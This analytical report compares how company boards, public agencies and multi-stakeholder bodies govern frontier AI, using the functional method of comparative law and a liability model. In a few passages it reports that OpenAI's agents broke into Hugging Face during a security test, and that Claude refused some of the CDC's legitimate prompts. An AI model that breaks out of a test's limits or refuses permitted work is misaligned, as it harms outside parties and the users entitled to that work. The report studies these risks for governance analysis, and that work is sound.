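# Comparing corporate, governmental and multi-stakeholder governance of frontier AI

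## The three kinds of governance structure and the risks they share

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single model can write software, answer questions about chemistry, summarise a contract and operate other programs. The small number of companies that train these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, are known as developers. The governance of frontier AI concerns who may decide what developers build, test and release, and who may check or reverse those decisions. Company boards, public agencies and multi-stakeholder bodies all claim some of this authority.

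Lawmakers have mostly defined frontier models by the number of computing operations used to train them. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's main law on frontier developers sets its threshold at 10^26, ten times higher. A fixed threshold is easy to apply, but as models improve, it eventually also covers models that are no longer at the frontier.

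### Risks that fall on outsiders

A shared societal risk is a possible harm from frontier AI that would fall largely on people outside the company that built the model. By contrast, the owners bear most of the loss from an ordinary business risk, such as a product that nobody buys.

One such risk is misuse. A model that helps an engineer find a flaw in a program can help an intruder find the same flaw, and much of what a biologist needs to know to treat a disease would also help an attacker spread it. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to try to break into about thirty organisations. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that the largest developers have continued to ask for more oversight of cyber attacks and biological weapons. In December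 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, cited a recent surge in cyber attacks as a reason to act, although the surge alone does not show that AI caused it.

Another shared risk is loss of control over AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out a series of steps without a person prompting each one. During a security test in July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and code. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) counts the break-in among the reasons developers now want common safety standards. The risk is shared because a test run by one company led to a break-in at another.

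The last risk is a race between developers that leaves no time for checks. A race does damage indirectly, by making misuse and loss of control more likely. A developer that spends two extra months on tests may fall two months behind a rival that does not. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has repeatedly called for a slowdown on safety grounds, as The National notes. Anthropic could slow its own work without asking anyone, so his call for a general slowdown suggests that he sees the problem as competition between companies more than anything inside his own. His appeal is partly self-interested, since he also wants tighter limits on China's access to chips, which would protect the lead of American developers.

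Governments and companies have said publicly that they share these risks. In the "Paris call for AI safety and security" of November 2026, six governments and ten AI companies declared that no state, company or international organisation could manage all of them alone. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the governments of the United States and China did not sign, nor did Google or Meta.

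### What counts as a governance structure

A governance structure is an arrangement that gives identified people or bodies the right to make, check or overrule decisions about frontier AI. Declarations do not meet this definition. Signatories of the Paris call promised to permit some independent testing and to shut systems down when things go wrong, but BetaKit found it unclear how anyone would enforce these promises. King Charles III launched the Dumfries House Principles at Buckingham Palace in December 2026, with executives from six technology companies present. The principles ask developers and deployers to share responsibility for foreseeable harms, but give nobody the right to decide whether a developer has done so.

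The real structures differ in where their power comes from, who appoints their decision-makers, whom those decision-makers answer to, and what they can compel.

### Company boards

A board's power comes from company law and from ownership. Directors supervise the company and choose its chief executive, so they can order it to delay a release, spend more on testing or stop a training run. Their orders bind every employee but no one outside the company. OpenAI's directors, for example, cannot delay a Google model or inspect one.

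AI companies choose their directors in different ways. Shareholders elect the directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company, where the two founders hold roughly half of all votes because their shares carry ten votes each. At OpenAI, a non-profit foundation appoints the directors of the business. At Anthropic, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can choose a majority of the directors. The people who would suffer from a cyber attack or a runaway AI agent cannot vote a director out at any of these companies. Directors answer to whoever appointed them and, if they neglect their legal duties, to a court.

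Governments sometimes give company boards a public task. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have signed a voluntary accord with the White House on controlling their own models. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates they agreed on in December 2026. The companies are to have an external auditor by 31 December, and an independent board committee is to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance, though the White House described the meeting as something the companies "will aim" for. A president asked for these committees, but they remain part of corporate governance because directors sit on them and the company decides what to do with the findings.

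### Public agencies

A public agency is a body whose powers over developers come from the state, whether or not it can compel them to act. Two of the best-known agencies in this field do not have that power.

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, which appoints its head and answers for it to the European Parliament and the EU's courts. The office enforces part of the EU AI Act, a 2024 law that sets duties for AI systems according to their risk and requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Since August 2026 the Commission, acting through the office, has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model, order a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

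The UK AI Security Institute is a unit of the British government and answers to ministers, who answer to Parliament. It has tested many frontier models before release, but only with the developers' agreement, and no statute gives it the power to require testing.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation works in the same way. It recently changed its name, replacing "AI" with "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its tasks, which include making voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cyber, biological and chemical risks. The list gives the centre no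 power to demand a model or stop one, but does include guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The same small staff therefore tests the industry's products and defends the industry abroad.

It has become harder to say whom that staff answers to. Officially, the centre reports through the Commerce Department, but two former officials told the Associated Press, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, that it had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously, though other facts in the article make a weak chain of command plausible. The centre hired and fired a director within days in April 2026, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute now fills in. The centre's budget is 10 million dollars a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. The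 White House also finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it by the following month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Binding American rules on frontier models come mainly from the states. According to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires certain developers to publish their safety frameworks, report specified critical incidents and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar publication and incident-reporting requirements for large developers.

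### Multi-stakeholder bodies

In a multi-stakeholder body, at least two of the following groups hold decision rights: companies, governments, researchers and civil society. Consultation alone does not count as a decision right. Public agencies often consult companies and campaigners, so counting it would make nearly every regulator a multi-stakeholder body.

The drafting of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI shows how fine the line can be between multi-stakeholder governance and government consultation. The AI Act calls for a code that spells out how developers can meet their duties. The AI Office appointed independent experts, many of them academics, to chair the working groups. About a thousand participants from companies, universities and civil society commented on successive drafts, and the experts decided what went into the text. The Commission and the EU's member states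 then judged whether the result was adequate. Because researchers held the right to draft and governments the right to approve, the process counts as multi-stakeholder, even though the companies and campaign groups that took part could only comment.

On the other questions, the drafting group looks weak. Its authority came from the Act, the AI Office appointed its chairs, and it had no power to compel anyone. Developers could choose whether to sign the finished code in 2025, and Meta refused. The AI Office follows up with those that did sign, so any force the code has comes from a public agency.

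### Bodies that need a second look

A body's name is a poor guide to who holds decision rights. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body, although its work on safety and standards sounds like a public function. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded it, as 李 recounts, and its member companies run it. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI is also an industry body, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic intend to launch without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). Outside experts may well advise such bodies, but that changes their classification only if the experts can outvote or overrule the companies.

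METR is a non-profit research organisation that measures what AI models can do and how they behave. Developers give it access to their models, and some now promise evaluators a place inside the company. But as the Associated Press observes, the large developers can limit outside evaluators' access or stop using them altogether. These evaluators have influence, sometimes a lot, but no right to keep checking if the developer changes its mind. METR is best described as a private evaluator that other structures may use.

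California's scheme of private verifiers is harder to classify. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it into law on 9 September 2026 as SB 813, and GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text. The state's Government Operations Agency will designate "independent verification organizations" with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. A verifier may be a company, a non-profit, a university or a single person. The agency writes the criteria for designation and the procedures for suspending or ending it. Grounds for doing so include conflicts of interest, misrepresentation and lapses in cybersecurity. A verifier may take payment at market rates from the developer it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. It must report every year to the agency and the state legislature on its methods and funding.

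Stakeholders are guaranteed a role in the scheme, but only as advisers. The agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It must report the groups' findings to the legislature but does not have to adopt them.

Developers also do not have to hire a verifier, but they have a legal incentive to do so. If someone sues over harm from a model, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes this as a possible mitigating factor but notes that the exact meaning is unclear. From January 2029, a companion law, AB 1405, will require auditors to register with the state before carrying out any audit needed for compliance with California's AI laws.

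Earlier drafts of the bill, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have created something stronger. The Attorney General would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms, and these would have certified models and withdrawn certificates from those that fell short. In one version, a developer with a certified model would have been presumed in court to have taken reasonable care, which would have made a certificate worth buying. According to the legislative summaries of these drafts, the organisation had to be private and have an acceptable plan for reducing risk. The summaries list no seats for government, researchers or the public, so a "multistakeholder" organisation could have been an ordinary private certifier. The final law dropped the name, the power to certify and the presumption of reasonable care.

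The scheme is a hybrid. The state decides who may act as a designated verifier, the verifier makes its own findings, and the developer decides whether to give it access. The state has too little control over developers for the scheme to count as a public agency, and the working groups don't make decisions, so it isn't multi-stakeholder either. This division of power may change. On 18 September 2026 Newsom ordered the agency to publish its criteria by May 2027, ahead of the statutory deadline of January 2028, and asked for recommendations on placing verifiers inside frontier developers and on a "kill switch" that the government could verify.

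The table below leaves hybrids out, since each would need more than one column.

| | Company board | Public agency | Multi-stakeholder body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does its power come from? | Company law and ownership | Statute or a government decision | Agreement among the groups, or a task set by law |
| Who appoints its decision-makers? | Shareholders, or a foundation or trust with that right | Ministers, commissioners or senior officials | The participating groups, or the agency that convenes them |
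| Whom do they answer to? | Those who appointed them, and courts | The government, the legislature and courts | Those who appointed them, often loosely |
| What can they compel? | Any lawful act inside the company, nothing at a rival | From fines and withdrawal of a model (EU) to nothing (UK institute, US centre) | Usually nothing, unless members agree to be bound or an agency enforces the result |

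## How a functional comparison is made

Company boards, public agencies and multi-stakeholder bodies differ so much in their powers and legal origins that comparing their rules one by one would mostly produce a list of differences. Comparative lawyers have long had the same difficulty with national legal systems. Their best-known solution is the functional method, in which they start from a practical problem and examine what each system does about it.

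### Where the method comes from

The jurist Ernst Rabel developed the method in Germany in the 1920s. Brand (2007), in *Conceptual Comparisons*, traces it to two practical tasks.

Rabel proposed using functional comparison for two tasks. The first was to classify legal rules in disputes that cross borders. A court has to classify such a dispute before it can decide which country's law applies, and countries classify differently. In an example from *The Functional Method of Comparative Law* (Michaels, 2006), one country protects a surviving spouse through inheritance law and another through family law. A judge who looks only under "inheritance" will miss the second country's protection. The second task was to draft a uniform law for the international sale of goods. Rabel expected a common or best solution to emerge if the drafters ignored each country's legal concepts and compared the consequences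 of its rules.

Rabel never turned this into a theory. Michaels describes Rabel's approach as deliberately pragmatic and credits Rabel's student Max Rheinstein with presenting it to American lawyers as a method. Konrad Zweigert and Hein Kötz later wrote the standard statement of it, in a short chapter of a textbook first published around 1970. They argued that law exists to solve social problems, that all societies face much the same problems, and that lawyers can therefore compare any rules that solve the same one. Zweigert had little patience with debates about method, and the chapter left much unexplained.

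Michaels tried to supply the missing theory. He found seven ideas of function in law, philosophy and the social sciences, which comparative lawyers mixed freely. A function could mean a purpose built into an institution, for example, or whatever keeps a society stable. Michaels based his own theory on "equivalence functionalism", which treats an institution as one of several possible responses to a problem. This approach suits frontier AI, where governments and companies are still choosing between responses and nobody can assume that the existing ones are there because they work.

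### Function, point of comparison and equivalence

In Michaels's version, a function is the relation between a problem and the institution that responds to it, which may differ from what the institution's founders intended. The sociologist Robert Merton distinguished manifest functions, which the participants intend and recognise, from latent functions, which they neither intend nor recognise. The manifest function of a board safety committee is to review safety measures, but the committee may also reassure investors, even if nobody set it up for that purpose.

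The point of comparison (*tertium comparationis*) is the common element that makes two things comparable. In the functional method, that element is the function they serve. *Comparative Law*, an encyclopedia entry (Max-EuP 2012), gives an example from contract law. English law generally requires "consideration", meaning each side must give something in return for the other's promise. German law instead has formal requirements for some contracts. Both requirements discourage people from rushing into contracts and provide evidence that a promise is serious. Someone who searched German law for "consideration" could easily conclude that it offered no such protection.

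Michaels also expresses the idea in a notation adapted from the philosopher Ernst Cassirer. In simplified form, *a* stands for a problem, *x* for a system and *y* for an institution. Two systems' responses are then (*a*, *x*₁, *y*₁) and (*a*, *x*₂, *y*₂), which share only *a*. For frontier AI, *a* might be the risk that a dangerous capability goes unnoticed. If *x*₁ is a company, *y*₁ might be a report to its directors, and if *x*₂ is a state, *y*₂ might be a government test. The notation keeps these differences visible, and differences between the systems may explain those between the institutions, since a company and a state have different means available.

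Functional equivalents are different institutions that respond to the same problem. Michaels's main example is insurance and tort law, which allows injured people to sue those who harmed them. Both compensate accident victims, but they may have little else in common. Tort law may deter careless behaviour or encourage lawsuits, while insurance may do neither. Tort law also creates work for judges, and insurance for insurers. Michaels warns against concluding that the two are "really" the same, because a society that chooses tort law to compensate victims has partly chosen against insurance. Calling them equivalent also does not show which is better, only that both respond to the same problem.

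### What the presumption of similarity presumes

Zweigert added a presumption of similarity, the working assumption that different systems face similar problems and have some institution that deals with each of them. He and Kötz advised comparatists who found no equivalent in a foreign system to check whether their original question was purely functional and whether they had searched widely enough. They also made the stronger claim, quoted by Brand, that legal systems have the same or very similar solutions to the same problems, "even as to detail". A comparatist who believes this will treat any large difference as a probable mistake in the comparison.

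Michaels defends a much narrower presumption. He presumes that if a society has problem *a*, it has some institution *y* that responds to it, and that different responses to *a* are equivalent in that respect. This equivalence is true by definition, as Michaels accepts, because a comparatist who selects institutions that respond to one problem will find that they all respond to it. He does not presume that the institutions are alike, or that the problems are. Whether boards, agencies and multi-stakeholder bodies share a problem is a separate dispute.

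The first part can be false. Zweigert justified it by arguing that a society needs such institutions to survive. This is more convincing for contracts and accidents, which societies have dealt with for centuries, than for frontier AI, which is only a few years old. Failed arrangements have had too little time to disappear. In any case, Merton argued that only research can establish whether a particular institution does anything useful.

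For frontier AI, it is therefore safest to treat the presumption as a reason to keep looking. A problem that no statute covers may still be handled through company practice, contracts or informal habits, so a comparatist should check those too. A comparatist who still finds no response can report the gap as a finding.

### Objections from context and difference

*‘Difference’ and ‘Similarity’ in Comparative Law* (Stephenson, 2025) reviews the best-known criticisms of the functional method before defending it. Günter Frankenberg objects that functionalists separate legal solutions from their social, political, economic and cultural context. In his view, they also treat function as a fact about the world, when it is only a device for ordering the world. His criticism fairly applies to Zweigert and Kötz, who told comparatists to strip each solution of its "national doctrinal overtones".

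Pierre Legrand goes further and calls functionalism "a vast equivalency-producing machine". He regards law as part of a culture, so he thinks any outsider's account of it is an interpretation shaped by the outsider's own culture. He argues that anyone using a method designed to find similarities will find them and overlook whatever is truly foreign.

Michaels agrees with Frankenberg that function is a device. In his version, comparatists construct the problem themselves and offer the result as one interpretation among several. On context, he answers that a functional account has to cover the effects of rules and responses outside the law, which requires knowing more about a society than its statutes. He admits that few comparatists do this. On similarity, he points out that equivalence in one function leaves all other differences in place.

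Stephenson's defence goes back to Rabel, who, as Stephenson reads him, placed law firmly in its wider context. Stephenson argues that the critics confuse levels of abstraction. Two institutions can be alike when described in general terms and different when described in detail, and both descriptions can be correct.

These replies work better as advice on how to compare than as a defence of what comparatists have usually done. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, for example, are functional equivalents for finding dangerous capabilities, since both rely on voluntary testing. A comparison that stopped there would miss the American centre's second task, defending the industry abroad, and its much smaller budget.

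A preference for similarity can also serve particular interests. A developer that opposes a new law may argue that its own safety committee already performs the same function. That might be true, but showing it would take evidence of how the committee works. Legrand's point about culture also applies within one country. Two companies with identical reporting rules will learn different things from their staff if employees at one are afraid to speak.

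Brand would abandon the functional method and start from carefully defined concepts instead. He notes that other social sciences began to abandon it in the 1970s. Sorting governance structures by who appoints their decision-makers and what they can compel is roughly this kind of comparison. It clarifies what the structures are, but it cannot show whether any of them addresses a particular risk.

### The procedure, with an example

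Brand summarises the traditional procedure in three steps: choose a practical problem, describe how each legal system resolves it, then list, explain and evaluate the similarities and differences. For frontier AI, it helps to divide the work more finely:

1. State the problem without the vocabulary of any one structure.
2. Split it into functions that are small enough to observe.
3. Look for every response, including those outside the law.
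4. Describe how each response works in practice.
5. Record what each response leaves undone.

Suppose someone outside the project needs to learn of a dangerous capability before release. A more neutral question than most is whether anyone outside the team building the model finds out in time that it can do something dangerous. Asking whether the law requires a safety test covers only a public response, and asking whether the safety committee receives a briefing covers only a corporate one.

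Even this wording affects the result. Directors are outside the team, so a report to the board counts as a response. If the question said "outside the company", every board would fail by definition. The deadline "before release" suits the risk of misuse, since most criminals can use a model only once it is available. But the deadline has to be earlier for loss of control, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

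The problem contains three smaller functions: looking for the capability, reporting the result outside the team, and giving whoever receives it a way to check it. Deciding what to do next belongs to a different function, stopping work. Mixing the two in a comparison would make an agency with excellent information but no power to act look as if it had learned nothing.

Formally, managers can report test results to directors, the UK institute can test a model by agreement, and the EU AI Office can demand documents or carry out its own evaluation. An Australian parliamentary committee has proposed embedded evaluators, who would be outside assessors working inside a developer. They would have "employee-like access" to its systems and activities, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026). The proposal is not yet law.

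A multi-stakeholder response is harder to find. The group that drafted the EU's Code of Practice set out what developers should do, but it was not set up to receive test results.

Staff can also speak out, even if no procedure invites them to. UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) recounts how former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told MPs in October 2026 that they had left over safety concerns. MPs then put this evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. The witnesses described broad concerns, but an employee could pass on a specific test result in the same way. A search limited to statutes and company rules would miss this response.

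The next step is to find out how the responses work in practice, which can differ from their legal form. Michaels gives an example from international trade. Japan monitored its semiconductor companies, and European governments complained that this effectively stopped the companies from exporting below certain prices. Japan answered that monitoring was not a restriction. A trade panel held that the legal form did not matter if the monitoring operated like a binding rule.

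By the same reasoning, voluntary testing in Britain could work like compulsory testing if developers felt unable to refuse. The institute's record of testing before release is some evidence that they feel this way. But a developer that expected a good result would probably have agreed anyway, so the informative cases are those in which a developer had a reason to refuse.

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, or action when the public and company assessments differ. The government has continued to rely on voluntary cooperation. After the prime minister appeared before another committee, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* described independent evaluation by the institute as something he was "offering" to companies.

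Staff can also find it hard to use a legal right to report dangers, and the right helps them less if they would lose money by speaking out. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, former employees described commercial pressures, contractual restrictions and financial disincentives that can discourage staff from raising concerns.

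The final step is to record what remains undone:

| Response | Who learns of the capability | What it leaves undone |
|---|---|---|
| Managers report to the board | Directors | The public may learn nothing, and directors depend on what managers choose to test and report |
| The UK institute tests by agreement | Government specialists | A developer can refuse |
| The EU AI Office demands documents or evaluates the model | A regulator | The office has to ask in time, and documents contain only what the developer recorded |
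| Embedded evaluators work inside the developer (proposed in Australia) | Outside assessors | Nothing happens until the proposal becomes law |
| Staff speak out | MPs, journalists or the public | Someone has to take a personal risk, and outsiders may be unable to check the claim |

### Ten gaps as a checklist

Anyone who compares governance structures can bias the result by choosing problems that favour one of them. Using a list that someone else drew up for another purpose helps prevent this. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, published such a list on 18 November 2026. It identified ten gaps in the safeguards of Britain, which has no law specifically on the safety of frontier AI.

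This report compares the three governance structures on five functions: setting limits, getting and checking information, stopping work, responding to incidents, and showing restraint under competition. The committee describes several gaps as missing laws, which would make every board look inadequate from the start. The table therefore restates each gap as a problem and matches it to a function.

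| Gap in Britain's safeguards | The underlying problem | Function |
|---|---|---|
| No definitions of acceptable harm or risk thresholds | Each developer decides for itself how much risk is too much | Setting limits |
| No statutory power to access models | Outsiders see a model only if the developer agrees | Information |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Developers judge their own systems | Information |
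| Weak controls on training, internal use and containment | A model can cause harm before its release | Setting limits, stopping work |
| No required safety evidence before release | A model can reach the public before anyone has shown that it is safe | Information |
| No mandatory incident reporting | Others cannot learn from accidents and near misses | Responding to incidents |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | Only the developer can stop its own model | Stopping work |
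| Weak safeguards for irreversible release | Nobody can reliably recall a model once copies have spread | Setting limits, stopping work |
| Inadequate liability and redress | Victims may go without compensation, and the developer may escape the cost | Responding to incidents |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Staff who know of a danger have reasons to keep quiet | Information |

Four of the ten gaps concern information, more than any other function. Two gaps each belong under two functions. For example, an order to stop comes too late once a developer has published a model that anyone can copy, so the limit has to apply before release.

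None of the ten gaps covers the fifth function, restraint under competition. The committee was examining Britain's framework, and it noted that most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, beyond British jurisdiction. A British law that made one developer wait could not make a foreign rival wait too. The committee addresses this problem outside its list, by calling for international cooperation and a convention on AI safety. Anyone using the ten gaps as a checklist therefore has to add the fifth function.

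The list also reflects the law of one country. California already requires some developers to report critical incidents, and the EU can order a developer to withdraw a model. A gap in British law may matter less when the same developer has duties elsewhere.

### Structures inside one another

Comparative lawyers usually compare separate legal systems. French and German courts, for example, may borrow each other's ideas, but neither has authority over the other. Michaels considers this a shortcoming of the method, because it assumes that legal systems are separate and does not easily describe systems that overlap and depend on one another.

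Corporate, governmental and multi-stakeholder governance normally overlap in frontier AI. A developer's board has to comply with the EU AI Act if the company offers its models in Europe. The AI Office set up the group that drafted the Code of Practice, and the White House accord relies on committees of company directors.

The three structures are therefore not independent cases. If a board delays a model after a warning from its safety team, the directors may also have feared a European fine, in which case corporate governance shares the credit with the AI Office. One test of dependence is whether a response would still work if the other body disappeared. Without the AI Office, the board could still delay a model, though it might be less willing to. Government bodies can also depend on companies, as the UK institute does when it needs a developer's permission to test a model.

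Structures that depend on each other can also fail together. Directors, an auditor and an agency may all rely on the same tests run by the developer. If those tests miss a dangerous capability, all three may miss it, and counting them as three separate checks will exaggerate the protection. A comparison should therefore record where each body gets its information and authority, as well as how it uses them.

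European law offers a partial model for dealing with overlap. Max-EuP 2012 observes that EU law interacts with national law in complex ways, so lawyers have to compare member states' laws with each other and with EU law. Michaels points out that an EU directive requires a particular result but lets each member state choose the legal means. The AI Act similarly requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks but leaves a board some choice about how to do so. The board and the agency are then parts of a single response, and comparing them means identifying which part of the work each does.

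National arrangements can depend on each other too. Piper Alderman reports that the Australian committee suggested developers training models abroad could meet its evaluation requirements through the network of AI safety institutes. If Australia adopted this and accepted British results, a test that a developer can legally refuse in Britain could become a condition of doing business in Australia.

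## When the three structures face the same problem

The functional method compares different responses to one problem, so it can mislead if the problems differ. Suppose a company's directors want to avoid a ruinous lawsuit, while a regulator wants to prevent the harm that would lead to it. The two aims often require the same safeguards. But if the company would lose much less from the lawsuit than the public would from the harm, the directors could act in the company's interest and still leave most of the danger in place.

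### Can evidence settle the matter?

Comparative lawyers disagree about how to establish that two systems face the same problem. In *Overcoming the Mere Heuristic Aspirations of (Functional) Comparative Legal Research*, De Coninck criticises most of the field for its lack of interest in testing its claims against evidence. She proposes drawing on behavioural economics, which studies how people actually make decisions.

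Michaels (2010), in *Explanation and Interpretation in Functionalist Comparative Law*, replies to De Coninck using her own example, the endowment effect, which is people's tendency to value an object more when they already have it than when they would have to acquire it. De Coninck suggests that comparatists could start from this tendency and ask how each legal system deals with possession, instead of presuming that all systems share a problem.

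Michaels welcomes the interest in evidence but doubts that it can serve this purpose. Researchers observed the effect mostly among students in near-laboratory conditions, and a comparable experiment produced very different results in different cultures. It is also unclear whether the law protects possession because people value it, or people value possession because they grew up with laws that protect it.

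His most important objection is that the effect does not determine what the law should do about it. A legislature might protect possession strongly because people are attached to their things, or weakly so that this attachment does not prevent useful sales. Experiments cannot establish whether the attachment is a need to satisfy or an obstacle to remove, so someone has to decide.

Officials can also accept the same evidence about frontier AI but see different problems in it. Two officials can agree that a model is very good at finding flaws in software, but one concludes that few people should have it, and the other that everyone who defends a computer network should.

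Michaels therefore treats a shared problem as an interpretation. He denies that this means ignoring facts, and admits that his approach is not yet a full theory. He is right that a problem is an interpretation, but De Coninck's complaint still matters, because if no fact could count against an interpretation, a comparatist could declare any two institutions comparable. People can test the claim that a board and an agency face the same problem by checking, for example, who would pay for an accident and who could have prevented it.

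### Moving to a more general problem

When two systems do not share a specific problem, Michaels advises comparatists to look for a more general problem behind it. Many specific problems exist only because of how a society solved an earlier one. A country without capital markets, for example, has no shareholders to protect, but it may still have people who need protection from those they entrust with their property.

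Boards and agencies each have problems that the other does not. An agency may struggle to get documents from a developer, while directors can order their staff to produce them. Directors may worry about a delayed launch, but an agency has nothing to launch. Both face the more general problem of how someone outside the team building a model can learn in time that it is dangerous. They can be compared on this problem, and the agency's difficulty getting documents is then a relevant difference between them.

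Michaels warns that lists of basic social needs tend to be too abstract for useful comparison. Nearly every institution contributes to "the stability of society", so comparing boards and agencies on that basis would reveal very little. The best basis for comparison is usually the most specific problem that all the structures share.

Four conditions help to test whether they share it:

1. The decision-maker, or the people it answers to, would bear the loss.
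2. The decision-maker's own action can solve the problem.
3. The harm stays within its reach.
4. It has no competing task.

A structure that fails one of these may still do useful work, but on a different problem or only part of the original one.

### Who bears the loss

By definition, most of the loss from a shared societal risk falls on people outside the company. Liability law can shift some of that loss to the company by making it compensate the victims, but only up to what it can pay.

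Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed how companies behave when they are "judgment proof", meaning they cannot fully pay what a court orders. In one of his examples, an electric utility with assets of 100 million dollars considers building a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. Since the utility cannot lose more than it has, it may build a plant that is not worth the danger, or spend too little on safety.

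In simplified form, let *L* be the loss from an accident, *p* the chance of one in a given year and *W* the most a developer can pay. Society's expected loss is *p* × *L*. The developer's expected payment is *p* times the smaller of *L* and *W*.

The figures here are illustrative. A developer can pay at most $50 billion, and the chance of an accident is 1 per cent a year. A safeguard costing $1 billion a year would halve that chance.

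| | Accident causing a $500 billion loss | Accident causing a $40 billion loss |
|---|---|---|
| Society's expected loss per year, without and with the safeguard | $5 billion, then $2.5 billion | $0.4 billion, then $0.2 billion |
| Developer's expected payment per year, without and with the safeguard | $0.5 billion, then $0.25 billion | $0.4 billion, then $0.2 billion |
| What the safeguard saves society | $2.5 billion | $0.2 billion |
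| What the safeguard saves the developer | $0.25 billion | $0.2 billion |

In the larger accident, the safeguard saves society more than it costs but saves the developer only a quarter of its price. A developer that cared only about money would not buy it unless it stood to lose at least $200 billion. In the smaller accident, the developer can pay for the whole loss, and the safeguard is worth buying at $100 million but not at $1 billion for both the developer and society.

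This example assumes strict liability, which makes a developer pay for harm even if it was careful. Under a negligence rule, a developer that takes proper care pays nothing. If courts treated the safeguard as proper care, it would save the developer the full $0.5 billion a year instead of half that. For this reason, Shavell concludes that the problem is less severe under negligence. Even then, the safeguard in this example would cost twice what it saved the developer.

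For the smaller accident to satisfy the condition, courts must also make the developer pay in full. If victims of a cyber attack cannot show which model the attacker used, even a rich developer may pay nothing.

Public agencies meet this condition only indirectly. Officials do not pay for accidents themselves, but ministers answer to voters who would suffer from one, so they have a reason to care about losses far larger than any company could cover. They have less reason to care about a rare disaster that would probably happen after they had left office. A multi-stakeholder body can do better than a board if people at risk have a vote in it, but some of its members would still represent companies whose liability is limited.

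### Whether its own action can solve the problem

A developer can prevent some misuse without anyone else's help. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, describes the safeguards on the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's main AI model. These safeguards can detect in real time activity that the company considers harmful, and sometimes intervene.

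Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security users, gives Anthropic much less control. Its monitoring software records risk scores for users' prompts, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the software cannot affect what the model does. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but the company had no technical way to enforce it and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

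Anthropic could refuse to sell Claude Gov, or train it to behave in certain ways before delivery. After delivery, it had the problem of getting a customer to keep its promise. A board that limits use may face either problem, depending on where the model runs.

Some decisions also require knowledge that developers do not have. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, argues that the organisation using an AI system should have the final say over important actions the system takes on its behalf. The developer knows most about what the model can do, but the organisation knows more about its own contracts, legal duties and approval procedures. Wang still accepts that developers should place strong controls on the most dangerous capabilities. The paper promotes a particular system of controls for user organisations, so its preference for giving them the final say calls for some caution.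 But its point about knowledge is sound. A developer can stop a model from explaining how to make a pathogen, but it usually cannot tell whether a bank has approved a particular payment.

A race between developers fails this condition more plainly, since a company that slows down alone cannot make its rivals slow down too.

Public agencies also differ in whether they can act on what they learn. The EU AI Office can, while the UK AI Security Institute has to persuade the developer or ministers to act. Most multi-stakeholder bodies also have to persuade others to act.

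### Whether the harm stays within reach

In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of their prompts. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic worked promptly with the government and outside partners to make the model usable for the agency's work. The problem was small enough for a company to handle. It affected one customer, and Anthropic had the ability, a contract and a reason to fix it.

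When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI's managers could stop the agents but had no authority over Hugging Face's computers or staff.

A public agency's reach depends on its territory. A government that uses an AI model to check its citizens' tax returns can switch the model off, and anyone wronged can complain to that same government. Frontier developers and the people their models affect are rarely all in one country. California has authority over several of the largest developers, but most of the people their models could harm live elsewhere. Britain has to protect its population from models that companies mostly build abroad.

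Britain has every reason to count its own losses but has less power than California over the source of the harm, and California has less reason to count all of the losses. Even the EU AI Office could not stop someone on another continent from using a withdrawn model against a European hospital. Biological attacks are an even harder problem, since a disease can spread far from both the developer and the attacker.

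### Whether it has a competing task

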